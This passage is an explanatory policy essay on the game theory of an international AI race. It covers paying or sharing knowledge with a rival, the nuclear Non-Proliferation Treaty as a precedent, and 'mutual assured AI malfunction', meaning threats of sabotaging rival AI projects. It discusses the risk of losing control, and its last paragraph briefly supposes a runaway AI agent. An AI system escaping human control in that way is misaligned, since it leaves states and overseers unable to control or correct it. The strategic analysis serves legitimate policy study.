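Paying a rival not to race would work less well than sharing knowledge with it. Suppose the leader's knowledge is at 10 and the laggard's is at 6, and the laggard can race effectively if it is no more than 5 behind. The leader advances by 2 a year. If it pays the laggard to stand still, the gap grows to 6 after a year. The laggard is then no longer a threat, so the leader can stop paying, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. But if the leader shares 2 units of knowledge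 each year, the gap stays at 4, so the laggard remains a threat and the leader still has a reason to keep sharing.

When the rewards of leading are high, a deal requires a moderate gap between the rivals. A laggard that has almost caught up would rather race, and a leader that is very far ahead doesn't need a deal. This may make a deal on AI harder to reach, because President Trump thinks the American lead is large, while China may think it can catch up.

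Stafford and Trager find that such a pact can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly, partly because a leader cannot easily sell a new discovery while hiding it. This protection is weaker for AI, because a company can keep its best model private and use it to develop the next one.

Stafford and Trager cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think the help with civilian nuclear power mattered in countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, though they recognise that protection by nuclear-armed allies also kept states from building weapons.

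Civilian help can also spread weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had promised Canada not to use the reactor for weapons. It argued that the test was a "peaceful" explosion. AI makes this problem worse, because the same chips and methods can serve a hospital or an army. Inspectors can check whether a power station is diverting plutonium, but there is no equivalent inspection for a general-purpose model.

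The United States could offer China chips for ordinary use, or help with testing, in return for limits on China's largest training runs. The limits would need to be verified, and the offer would have to be worth more to China than an unrestricted programme. The United States already lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, but it asks for a share of the revenue rather than any restraint from China.

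### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a way to stop an AI race without a negotiated agreement, which they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and cyberattacks that covertly spoil a training run, and in the worst case bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.

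The threat of sabotage lowers the payoff from racing alone without requiring trust or an agreement. In the earlier model, racing alone against a paused rival has a payoff of 0.50 at a 5% risk of losing control. If successful sabotage instead leaves the racing state with a payoff of −1, that state would rather not race once the chance of successful sabotage is above one third.

But the rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. It loses 1.40 on average if it lets the other state race alone, so sabotage with a 50% chance of success reduces its average loss by 0.70. If the attack also has a 2% chance of starting a war in which the rival would lose 50, that risk adds an average loss of 1.0, which is more than the attack gains. A state that knows this may ignore the threat. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states make the steps of escalation clear and build data centres away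 from cities, which would make a war less likely but not rule it out.

In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered stopping China's nuclear programme by force and raised the subject with the Soviet Union, which showed no interest. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. States have been readier to attack weaker opponents, but these attacks have not always stopped their nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded a secret weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed around a thousand Iranian centrifuges by 2010, and Iran replaced them.

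Nuclear deterrence also has a much clearer trigger, because a state retaliates after an attack it can see. A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI has to act before the rival succeeds, while guessing how close it is. It could wait so long that the system may already exist and have copies elsewhere, or act so early that it attacks a company that was training a chatbot. Goldstein and Salib note that people still hotly dispute whether a trailing country could disable a leader's AI by force without starting a full-scale war.

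Threats of sabotage could also undermine the inspections that would make a pause possible. Someone who checks a data centre's power supply learns how to cut it off, so a state that expects an attack will want to keep inspectors out. Such a state would also be more likely to mistake a runaway AI agent for the start of an attack, and to doubt a rival that called to say it was an accident.
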